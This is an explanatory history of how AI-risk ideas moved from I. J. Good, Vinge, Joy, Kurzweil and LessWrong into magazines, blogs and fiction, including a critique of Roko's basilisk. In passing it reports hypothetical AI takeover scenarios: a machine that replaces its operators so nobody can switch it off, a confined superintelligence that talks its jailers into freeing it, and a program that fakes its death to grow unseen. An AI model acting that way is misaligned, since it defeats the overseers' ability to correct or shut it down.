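# How AI Safety Ideas Reached Technology Media and the Mainstream, and What That Did to the Field

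## The ideas, the channels and the questions

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The concern with the longest public history is that people could lose control of machines. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. For decades the idea appeared mainly in science fiction and a few scientists' speculative essays, and later on internet forums. It has since reached best-selling books, newspapers, online video and parliamentary speeches.

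### The core ideas

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, published the central argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion."

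The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument in stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI of at least human level, AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Most writers call AI++ superintelligence. The argument has three premises: AI will arrive, AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises are conditional on there being no "defeater", by which he means a disaster, a lack of desire to go on, or deliberate prevention. A reader can therefore accept the argument and still believe that governments could stop the process.

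A related argument concerns speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed would in theory have passed every limit. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical maximum.

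Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument two claims that sceptics have often doubted, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may soon approach the human level. He asks how fast they could improve from there. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold. In a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the same rise takes 17.9 months. Thorstad doubts that any process of discovery can sustain such a pace, because good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also worries about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but not the last tenth, the whole program runs at most ten times faster. Thorstad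 acknowledges that many defenders of the intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity in their models, so the dispute is over whether each improvement increases the ability to find the next one by more than the next one has become harder to find. The answer may differ by stage of production. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs new chip factories as well, where the delays are longest.

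People use the word Singularity more loosely than any of this. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay helped spread it, meant a point past which human forecasts fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that writers were mashing three theses together. The first is accelerating change, the idea that technology follows smooth, predictable curves, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The second is Vinge's event horizon, the idea that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. The strong versions of the three conflict, since nobody can extend a smooth curve to 2099 and also hold that the future becomes unknowable decades earlier. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity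 and described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to Kurzweil's meaning than to Good's.

None of these ideas settles whether the outcome would be good. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) supplied a term for the worst outcomes, existential risk, and applied it to any risk that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers extinction, but also a world in which people survive under conditions that rule out any recovery. It excludes a conventional world war, because humanity could eventually rebuild. In Bostrom's example involving AI, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and, without malice, it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He placed this scenario fourth in a rough ranking of sudden catastrophes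 by probability, behind nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war, and the switching-off of a computer simulation in which people might unknowingly be living.

A hopeful Singularity and a warning of extinction therefore share the premises that machines can far exceed people and, usually, that the change could come quickly. They differ on what the machines would aim at and whether people could correct them if the aims turned out wrong. Good's own writings express both the hope and the warning. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might bring Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to the filmmaker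 James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote in a 1998 biographical note that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from holding the machines back. Good never read the note out in public, and the story depends on Barrat's account of a copy that Good's former assistant gave him.

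The warning also does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvement of AI by human engineers might produce dangerous leaps in capability before any machine began to redesign itself. If Thorstad is right about growth, one argument for alarm fails but others remain.

### The communities and organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky, a co-founder, at first wanted to hasten superintelligence. Within months he began to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence, and the institute changed direction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's purpose as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The rationalist community, a network of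 people online and in the San Francisco Bay Area with a strong interest in probability, clear reasoning and AI, grew around Yudkowsky's writing. Its main forum is LessWrong, whose entry on the Singularity repeats Yudkowsky's division of ideas about the Singularity into three schools.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of them concluded that preventing human extinction deserved money that might otherwise go to global health, and the movement became an early source of staff and donations for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the field's largest early philanthropic funder. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of AI systems for six months. In the same year, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco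 published a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These groups share members, readers and donors, so it is hard to credit any one of them, or any one article about them, with bringing a given person into the field.

### The channels

Little of the early discussion passed through academic journals. Chalmers observed in 2010 that it had taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular media and books, and at Singularity Institute workshops. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many of the claims poorly supported. They also describe a debate dominated by blogs, books and commentaries. For a long time, then, the discussion itself happened in the popular channels, which also relayed finished research to outsiders, and each channel suits some versions of an idea better than others.

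The scenario appeared first in fiction, and Chalmers traces it back at least to a 1932 short story by John Campbell. Novelists and film-makers need characters and conflict, and a machine that kills people as a by-product of its calculations makes a poor villain, so they are tempted to give it hatred or ambition.

Editors of technology magazines and blogs look for novelty and for headlines that people will click. Good had written that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people *need* ever make, since machines would handle the rest. When the technology blog io9 ran an extract from Barrat's book, the headline called such a machine possibly "the last thing we ever invent", omitting "need" and with it the promise of leisure. Magazine writers also often present an idea through the oddity of the person who holds it. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky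 on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* begins with the interviewer's astonishment at clever people who believe preposterous things, and puts Yudkowsky next to a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. Yudkowsky had already described the result of such coverage in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he imagined a person who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and remembers only that some nerds expect something huge to happen.

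Popular books have room for premises and objections, but they usually argue for one side and tend to state claims more confidently than their sources do. Barrat, for example, calls Good's paragraph a proof, while Chalmers treats it as an argument whose first premise needs separate support. Books can also restore what shorter texts cut. Good's sentence about the last invention ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and Barrat complains, with some justification, that writers almost always drop it. Journalists are not the only ones who do this. Chalmers, writing for philosophers, ends his quotation just before the condition, though Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

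People who draft open letters want many signatures, so they include only what every signatory can accept. This favours a short text that makes a grave comparison and does not explain how the harm would happen. Such a text is easy to repeat, and Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament within months. Newspaper reporters need an event and somebody to quote, and a letter supplies both, along with famous people whose disagreements can crowd out the argument. A podcast guest can spend two hours on the reasoning, but often with a host who is in no position to challenge it, and before an audience that chose to listen. Video creators compete for the first few seconds of attention and must find pictures for things that do not yet exist.

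Most of this describes incentives. How far the coverage actually bends to them is something that researchers have to establish by counting.

### What publicity could have changed

Publicity could have affected the field in four ways. It could have drawn people into AI safety work, brought in money, or changed the field's standing among other scientists, officials and the technology industry. It could also have changed what the public understands, and not just what it has heard of, since a person can hear that AI might kill everyone without learning why anyone thinks so.

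Each effect could run in either direction. On standing, Chalmers guessed that the Singularity's speculative flavour had put academics off, while Bareis and colleagues say that support from acclaimed scientists has since given the warnings considerable legitimacy. Bareis and colleagues see that as a problem because they think speculation about uncontrollable machines gets in the way of regulating the harms AI does now, a charge known as the distraction hypothesis. Many AI safety advocates complain instead that reporters came to the subject late and treated it as science fiction for too long.

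Funding is the clearest example of why such claims are hard to test. Suppose a magazine profiles a small institute that studies AI risk in March, and a foundation gives the institute two million dollars in October. The order of events fits the claim that publicity brought the money, but it fits other explanations equally well. The foundation may have chosen the institute in January. The reporter may have written the profile because they heard that a large grant was coming. Or a startling new AI system, released in February, may have led both the reporter and the foundation to look for someone who understood the danger.

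Nobody can observe what would have happened without the profile, so the nearest substitute is a comparison with similar institutes. If five of them had no profile that year and four received grants anyway, the profile probably did little. If none of the five did, the case for an effect is stronger, though the reporter may have picked the institute that was most likely to succeed. Larger claims are also hard to attribute to publicity. Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis contributed to a large shift in effective altruist giving. That may well be true, but donors could have met the hypothesis in philosophy papers or on a forum, so it doesn't show that publicity contributed to the shift.

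Different kinds of evidence fill different gaps. Grant records give dates, amounts and sometimes a stated reason, but funders seldom list the articles they read. Interviews can reveal motives, though faulty memory and self-interest may distort the answers. Surveys of people who entered the field can show where they first heard of it, but they miss everyone the coverage put off, and the first article a person read may not be the one that persuaded them. Content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts, measures what reporters wrote but not what readers took from it. Audience figures measure exposure, which for video is counted in viewer-minutes (one minute watched by one person). Polls track public belief over time, but they mix the effect of the coverage with the effects of everything else that happened in the same months. Survey experiments come closest to the missing comparison because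 researchers randomly assign who sees which message, but the setting is artificial and an opinion given minutes later may not last.

Documented cases show a single path in detail, and Chalmers's is a good example. He says these ideas had interested him since he was a student, before he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997. He credits an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, a public conference that the campaigning Singularity Institute organised, with spurring him to think further about them. The paper that followed appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which later devoted a special issue to the Singularity. Because he was already interested, the invitation may have affected when he wrote the paper more than whether he wrote it.

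## From science fiction to technology blogs, 1965 to 2013

### Good's paper and HAL 9000

Magazine readers knew the fear of rebellious machines before Good gave an argument for it. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in Fortune, Burck (1964) traced the fear from the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein to the androids of science-fiction magazines, and thought the electronic computer had given it new force. Good's paper the following year added the idea of an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of neurons might represent meaning. He also told readers that the social effects of such a machine deserved emphasis outside science fiction.

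These ideas nevertheless first reached a mass audience through film. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), though accounts of the work differ. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says Good went briefly to Hollywood in 1967. The Virginia Tech library places the consulting before his move to America that year, which fits better with Kubrick having shot the film in England. Good's contribution is even less clear. The library's account presumes that HAL 9000, the film's murderous computer, owed much to him, and The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* says only that he "must have seemed the obvious man" to ask.

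The strongest evidence of Good's influence is in the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Clarke used the names of Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky to explain how HAL could think. In the novel, the two men discover how to make neural networks grow themselves. Clarke thus included Good's ideas about neural circuitry but not his intelligence explosion, since HAL never designs a successor. HAL kills because its orders conflict, and an astronaut disconnects it by hand.

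Good had no faith in that remedy. In a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, he pointed out that a clever machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and later replace them with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

Muehlhauser's timeline lists works of fiction as early statements of arguments that researchers later made in their own terms. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines built to guard people from harm follow that goal too literally, interfering with everything their owners do and lobotomising those who resist. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an arms race between the superpowers ends with a computer in control of the planet. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program that has learned to break into computers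 fakes its own death and gathers strength unseen. These plots contain real arguments, but a novelist only has to make an outcome believable within the story, so a reader may remember the outcome without having a view on whether it is likely.

### Vinge names the Singularity

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, came to the subject through a problem in writing fiction. The editor John W. Campbell had rejected his story about a superhumanly intelligent person, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge later extended the problem from one character to the whole future. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote about 900 words on it for the January 1983 issue of Omni, a glossy magazine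 that mixed science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

The metaphor comes from physics, where known laws and the ability to predict break down at the centre of a black hole. Vinge told Omni's readers that history would reach a similar point once people had created intelligences greater than their own. He complained that this prospect already made it impossible to write realistic stories about interstellar futures, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress. Vinge kept Good's central idea of superhuman intelligence but shifted the emphasis from how the intelligence grows to how little anyone can know afterwards. The idea also now had a name short enough for a headline.

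Novelists found ways around the wall. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to the SF Encyclopedia, Vinge's characters spend the crucial period in suspended time and return to an Earth without people. Charles Stross set *Singularity Sky* (2003) after the event, and in *Accelerando* (2005) he showed it through characters who stay recognisably human. These devices help a novelist keep the story about people, but they leave out what a safety researcher would most want to see, the months when someone might have intervened.

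The definition of the Singularity soon became looser. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", which Analog printed in April 1989, a character explains Singularity as the time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, and doesn't mention superhuman intelligence. Vernor Vinge thought that leaving it out missed the point. He credited the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of an "essential singularity" in human affairs, but objected that von Neumann seemed to mean only ordinary progress. Vinge argued that without superhuman minds, people would get a glut of technical riches but nothing stranger.

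He set this out at a NASA symposium in March 1993, in the essay that became his best-known work. It restored much of what the Omni column had left out. Vinge quoted Good at length but criticised him for stopping short. A machine of the sort Good described, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He doubted that anyone could lock such a machine up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, who would have years of their own time to devise helpful advice that happened to set them free. He also doubted that building rules into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the unrestrained kind. He thought this competition would also keep any government from preventing the Singularity, however frightened it was.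 Vinge described a future without a Singularity, in which engineers could no longer manage the complexity of new hardware and progress levelled off, but he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge had hoped that raising human intelligence with better computers and networks would be a safer route, but he wrote with regret that he could not show it would be. Few people who passed the essay on mentioned this. They instead quoted its opening, which forecasts superhuman intelligence within thirty years, followed by the sentence "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." In the next two sentences, Vinge asks whether people could avoid the change or guide it.

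The essay quickly reached magazines. Stewart Brand, the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, had come across the idea in one of Vinge's novels and asked him for an article. A revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared in that winter's Whole Earth Review. Wired followed with *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview by its executive editor. Much of the surviving conversation is about immortality, which Vinge compared to pouring a thimble of dark dye into ever larger baths until little of the original colour was left. According to the full headline, preserved in Elon University's record of early predictions about the internet, Vinge believed that machines were about to rule people as people had ruled the animals. The headline writer had presented a comparison about the size of the change as a prediction of conquest. In the interview, Vinge called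 the rise of humanity among the animals the closest analogy and said that what came afterwards was unknowable.

Specialists were arguing about that comparison in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology optimists. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge and Yudkowsky whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

### Bill Joy's essay in Wired

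*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired cover story, warned that new technology might end the human species. Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written software that much of the internet ran on, so nobody could dismiss him as an outsider. Wired was a surprising place for the warning because it had spent the 1990s promoting the digital age.

Joy told his readers how he had come to worry. In the autumn of 1998 he was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil argued that people would merge with robots, and Searle replied that robots could never be conscious. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he changed his mind when he heard a man he respected talk about them as a near prospect. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a largely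 hopeful book. The passage that troubled Joy most described people who hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Kurzweil had taken it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and Joy passed its argument on to Wired's readers.

The argument Joy built on it differs from Good's. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves, so a single release could keep spreading in a way that a bomb cannot. Unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies would also need no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone might let a small group cause mass destruction. His concern about AI rested on a projection of computing power. Joy had expected progress in chips to slow around 2010, but advances in molecular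 electronics persuaded him that it could continue for thirty more years. At one doubling every eighteen months, machines would be about a million times as powerful by 2030. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that it was a small step from there to robots that made improved copies of themselves. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work, which he called relinquishment.

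Joy also wrote that *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, had made him feel calm about the future when he read it as a new book. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

In July, Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) described an overwhelming response to Joy's essay. Readers had discussed it with strangers on aeroplanes, set it as coursework, offered money and proposed conferences. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post on a mailing list whose members had already harshly criticised the essay, counted 85 readers' replies over about ten pages. Its writer had expected Wired's readers to attack Joy and was disappointed that most of them approved. According to a news report that scot (2000) forwarded to another mailing list in April, the essay had caused an instant media buzz, but Silicon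 Valley remained sceptical. These accounts are compatible, since people who are unimpressed by an article seldom write to the magazine about it.

Several critics disputed the projection. In a letter to Wired (*Letters to the Editor*), Davies objected that much AI research did not even tax the computers of the day, and that the real bottleneck was understanding intelligence. Michael Dertouzos of MIT likewise denied that faster chips meant smarter machines. Joy's view on this point has held up better than his critics expected, because computing power turned out to matter a great deal once researchers trained large neural networks, though progress also required new methods.

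A more lasting objection came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, compared Joy with the forecasters of the 1950s who promised a nuclear plant in every home. Those forecasters had left out the protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours that slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Joy, they argued, had the same tunnel vision. He counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all later ones trivial. But they gave him credit for raising the alarm, because Malthus and H. G. Wells had also foretold disasters that did not come, partly because the warnings roused people to act. This generous reading makes a forecaster almost impossible to refute, since he may have prevented any disaster that doesn't happen. Brown and Duguid also called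 robots "profoundly hampered by their inability to learn in any significant way", a claim that has held up much less well than their point about society.

Other readers wrote about Joy's politics or his fame. Trei (2000) named the remedy in the title of his message, *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, and urged people to take it seriously because Joy had a reputation to lose. Postrel's *Joy, to the World* called the essay a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto and treated the cover as a sign that Wired had regained its old talent for publicity. By October, Dixon (2000) was explaining the essay to readers of a New Jersey weekly in *Manifest Technology*, under the headline "Star Trek or Terminator?"

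The essay showed that a technology magazine could put extinction before a large audience. It did less to draw attention to the concern about AI in particular. Much of the criticism of Joy dealt with nanotechnology and relinquishment, and Good's question of how to keep a superior machine under control hardly came up. *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss's 2003 interview with Joy for Wired, called the essay "a Cassandra cry", after the prophetess whom nobody believed.

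### Kurzweil, the Summits and the magazine covers

Kurzweil answered Joy at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the Singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life, and he dated it to 2045. His charts continued past the point where Vinge had expected forecasts to fail. In his version people mostly merge with their machines, so who controls whom becomes a much less urgent question. In a long chapter on the dangers, he conceded that no purely technical strategy could guarantee protection against a hostile superintelligence, but the 2045 date and the prospect of living for ever were easier to publicize.

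From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summit, which began at Stanford University and later alternated between California and New York. The first programme included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, as well as doubters such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. This was clever publicity for a small institute, because journalists who came for Kurzweil could also hear Yudkowsky. The audience included philosophers, engineers and investors, among them Peter Thiel, whom the founders of the AI company DeepMind met around the 2010 event. But the association with Kurzweil also caused confusion about what "the Singularity" meant. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that writers conflated three different ideas, yet he and his colleagues did something similar in the institute's own overview. They wrote that later authors had called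 Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", and they cited Vinge and Kurzweil together as if the two had meant the same thing.

Engineers got a more sceptical treatment in June 2008, when IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special issue on the Singularity. Vinge wrote about the signs to look for, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about growth. The science journalist John Horgan and the physicist Richard Jones argued that brains and nanotechnology were far harder than believers supposed. Much of the issue was about consciousness, as Joy's hotel bar conversation had been. Good's argument doesn't depend on consciousness, because a machine that designs better machines could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

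The idea reached general readers in February 2011, when TIME ran Lev Grossman's profile of Kurzweil and his followers under the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Inside, Grossman reported that the Singularity Institute wanted to make sure that advanced AI would be friendly, and he remarked that bringing a superior life form into one's own habitat was a basic Darwinian mistake. People who saw only the cover would have missed this warning. Two months later, a New Yorker writer quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction credited the word "singularity" to Kurzweil and explained it as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind "if not stronger". This account left out Vinge and his insistence on superhuman minds.

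The Singularity Institute handed the Singularity Summit over to Singularity University, a separate school that Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013 it dropped "Singularity" from its own name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Technology blogs and their sources

Blogs changed the pace and scale of this. On Slashdot, readers submitted a link with a short summary, and hundreds of others might argue beneath it, often without opening the link. Boing Boing had direct ties to the subject through Cory Doctorow, one of its editors, who spoke at the first Singularity Summit and later wrote a comic novel with Stross called *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Gizmodo covered gadgets, and its sister site io9, which opened in 2008, covered both science and science fiction. Stories about superintelligence fit well on io9, where they appeared alongside coverage of films.

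Comparing a few posts with their sources gives a sense of where the distortion occurred. In 2000, the blog of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, reported Dertouzos's reply to Joy. The post, *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, consists largely of quotations joined by ellipses. The editors expressed their own view in a joke above it, labelling the story "from the relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful dept." The institute had a stake in the dispute, since Joy had called some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive. The post distorts the debate through its selection of quotations, from which readers learned why Dertouzos rejected relinquishment but very little about why Joy had proposed it.

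The second example, History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, wrongly dates the Omni column to January 1993, ten years late, which makes the NASA essay seem to follow it by two months. The page also credits Vinge with a claim about the first "ultraintelligent machine", which was Good's term, and uses the title of the essay's first section as the title of the whole essay. That last mistake may have come from a copy like the one on Kurzweil's website, which had reprinted the essay as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993). Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* made the date easy to correct by reproducing a reader's scan of the original Omni page.

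io9 ran an extract from Barrat's *Our Final Invention* under a headline that cut a word from Good's sentence. The extract took about eighteen minutes to read, far more space than a newspaper would have given the subject. The editors also repeated Barrat's mistake of placing Good in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park, when he worked in Hut Eight. At the extract's climax, Barrat reads Good's 1998 biographical note in a car park and finds that the optimist had changed sides, a discovery that "turned everything around". The published record suggests a less dramatic change. Good had written in 1959 that machines might exterminate humanity and had worried about the off-switch in 1970, and an obituarist in The Independent had already mentioned his occasional suspicion that computers might become dangerous. The note's closing remark, that people would probably build the machine in their own image, had also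 appeared in the introduction to the 1965 paper. Good did grow more pessimistic, but Barrat needed a reversal to end a chapter, and the io9 editors had no reason to check such a readable story.

None of these writers invented anything. Some of the original meaning was lost through the headlines, the choice of quotations and the way the stories were structured, but readers could have recovered most of it by following the link.

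### A novel that teaches reasoning

Yudkowsky meanwhile went back to fiction, with a different purpose from Vinge's. In February 2010 he began serializing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on a fan fiction website, and he finished it in March 2015 after 122 chapters. He signed it "Less Wrong" to direct readers to the forum.

J. K. Rowling's Harry grows up neglected by an aunt and uncle, but in Yudkowsky's novel the aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the school of magic having read a great deal of science. AI hardly appears. Yudkowsky had come to believe that people reasoned badly about AI because they reasoned badly in general, and he had already written hundreds of essays on the subject. The novel puts the same lessons into scenes. In an early chapter Harry gives Hermione a test that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. He tells her that the numbers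 2, 4, 6 obey a rule and invites her to discover it by proposing other triplets. She proposes only triplets that fit the rule she has in mind, is told each time that they pass, and announces the wrong rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, which she could have discovered only by trying a triplet she expected to fail. A reader who makes the same mistake learns something about confirmation bias that a definition may not teach.

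Yudkowsky also made the plot depend on his readers. Near the end, he left Harry surrounded and about to die, listed what Harry had with him, and gave readers sixty hours to find a way out. The story would have had a shorter, sadder ending if they had failed, but they found a solution.

Jones and Ryan had earlier given readers a frightening outcome with little of the reasoning behind it, whereas Yudkowsky began with a way of reasoning and left the outcome for later. Critics have found his hero insufferable and the lessons smug. Teaching through a story also has a built-in weakness, because the author decides which experiments work. Only surveys of people entering the field could show how many readers went on to AI safety.

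### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong member who called himself Roko posted an argument about a benevolent superintelligence. Such a machine would save many lives, so more people would die for each day its creation was delayed. It would therefore want people in the past to have given everything they could to bring it about. It could not change the past, but those people might foresee how it would behave, and some would give more if they expected it to punish anyone who had known about the danger to humanity and held back money. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing such people, if necessary by tormenting simulated copies of the dead. People who had never thought about the matter would be safe, because a threat cannot influence someone who has never conceived of it.

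The argument has serious gaps. Once the machine exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change whether they donated. The threat could work only if a person's forecast of the machine's decision were so closely tied to the decision itself that neither could differ without the other, and no human can model a superintelligence in that detail. A person who resolves to ignore all such threats also removes any reason to make them. It is just as easy to imagine a machine that punishes people for having *helped* to build it, which is an old difficulty with Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

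Yudkowsky replied furiously, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. He later said that he had never accepted the argument, but had been angry that somebody who believed he had found a harmful idea would publish it, and had worried that some better version might work. The ban suggested to outsiders that the forum's leaders were frightened. Someone named the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the monster that kills whoever looks at it, and critics elsewhere on the internet kept copies of the post and wrote explanations. Because members could not discuss it on LessWrong, the best rebuttals were missing from the first place a curious reader would look.

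Slate brought Roko's basilisk to a general audience in July 2014 with David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". It opened with a mock warning that reading on might condemn the reader to eternal torment. Auerbach explained the decision theory with some care and plainly did not believe the conclusion, but the story had still changed in two ways since 2010. Roko had written about donors who knew of existential risks and gave less than they could, while the popular version threatens anyone who has heard of the basilisk, which makes it much more effective as a dare to readers. The idea was also now presented as a belief of LessWrong as a whole, although it came from one member's post, which the forum's founder had condemned.

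Roko's basilisk is now the only thing many outsiders know about the rationalist community. It had a villain with a motive, a forbidden text and a reader in personal danger, all of which the case for AI safety lacked as a story. It also revived the vengeful computer of older fiction, such as Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a machine tortures the last people alive. Yudkowsky and journalists share the blame for its fame. If he had left the post up and replied calmly, it might well have been forgotten among thousands of others.

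### What the documents can settle

Dated texts are good evidence for who read whom. They show that Brand came to the idea through a novel, that Kaczynski's paragraph reached Joy through Kurzweil, and that the New Yorker credited Kurzweil with a word that Vinge had used in print 28 years earlier. They also show that the idea spread across several magazines partly through conversation among acquaintances who edited and wrote for them. In March 2000 Max More, a founder of the Extropians, mentioned a private Wired mailing list where Joy's essay was being discussed. Clements (2000), in *Re*, quotes his message, which names Joy, Brand and the writer Charles Platt. Vinge had cited Platt in 1993 for his jibe that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years.

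The record is incomplete, though. Members of the Extropians list agreed to keep its early discussions private, and Muehlhauser could not make them public when he compiled his history. Published columns survive better than emails and conversations in bars, so a history written from documents will tend to give publications too much credit.

Changes of mind are harder still to trace. Joy recorded when and where his mind changed and which book was involved, which is rare, and even he credits a conversation first. Wired printed 85 replies from other readers, but its editors selected them from people who cared enough to write. *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000) mentions that the magazine Brill's Content put Joy on its influence list for 2000, but that list records the opinion of the magazine's editors. Yudkowsky began to worry about superintelligence within a year or so of Joy's essay, but the timing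 alone is no evidence that the essay influenced him.

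## Five moments of mass attention, 2014 to 2026

Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil mostly reached people who already read about technology. Between 2014 and 2026, warnings about AI reached far larger audiences on five occasions. The first was tied to a Hollywood film and the last to a young researcher's resignation.

### Hawking, Bostrom and Wait But Why

On 1 May 2014 The Independent, a British newspaper, ran an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They were responding to *Transcendence*, a new film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, and argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short run on who controls it, and in the long run on whether anyone can. The film did poorly, but it gave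 editors a reason to run the piece. The headline named only Hawking, the most famous of the four, although Russell knew the field best and had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

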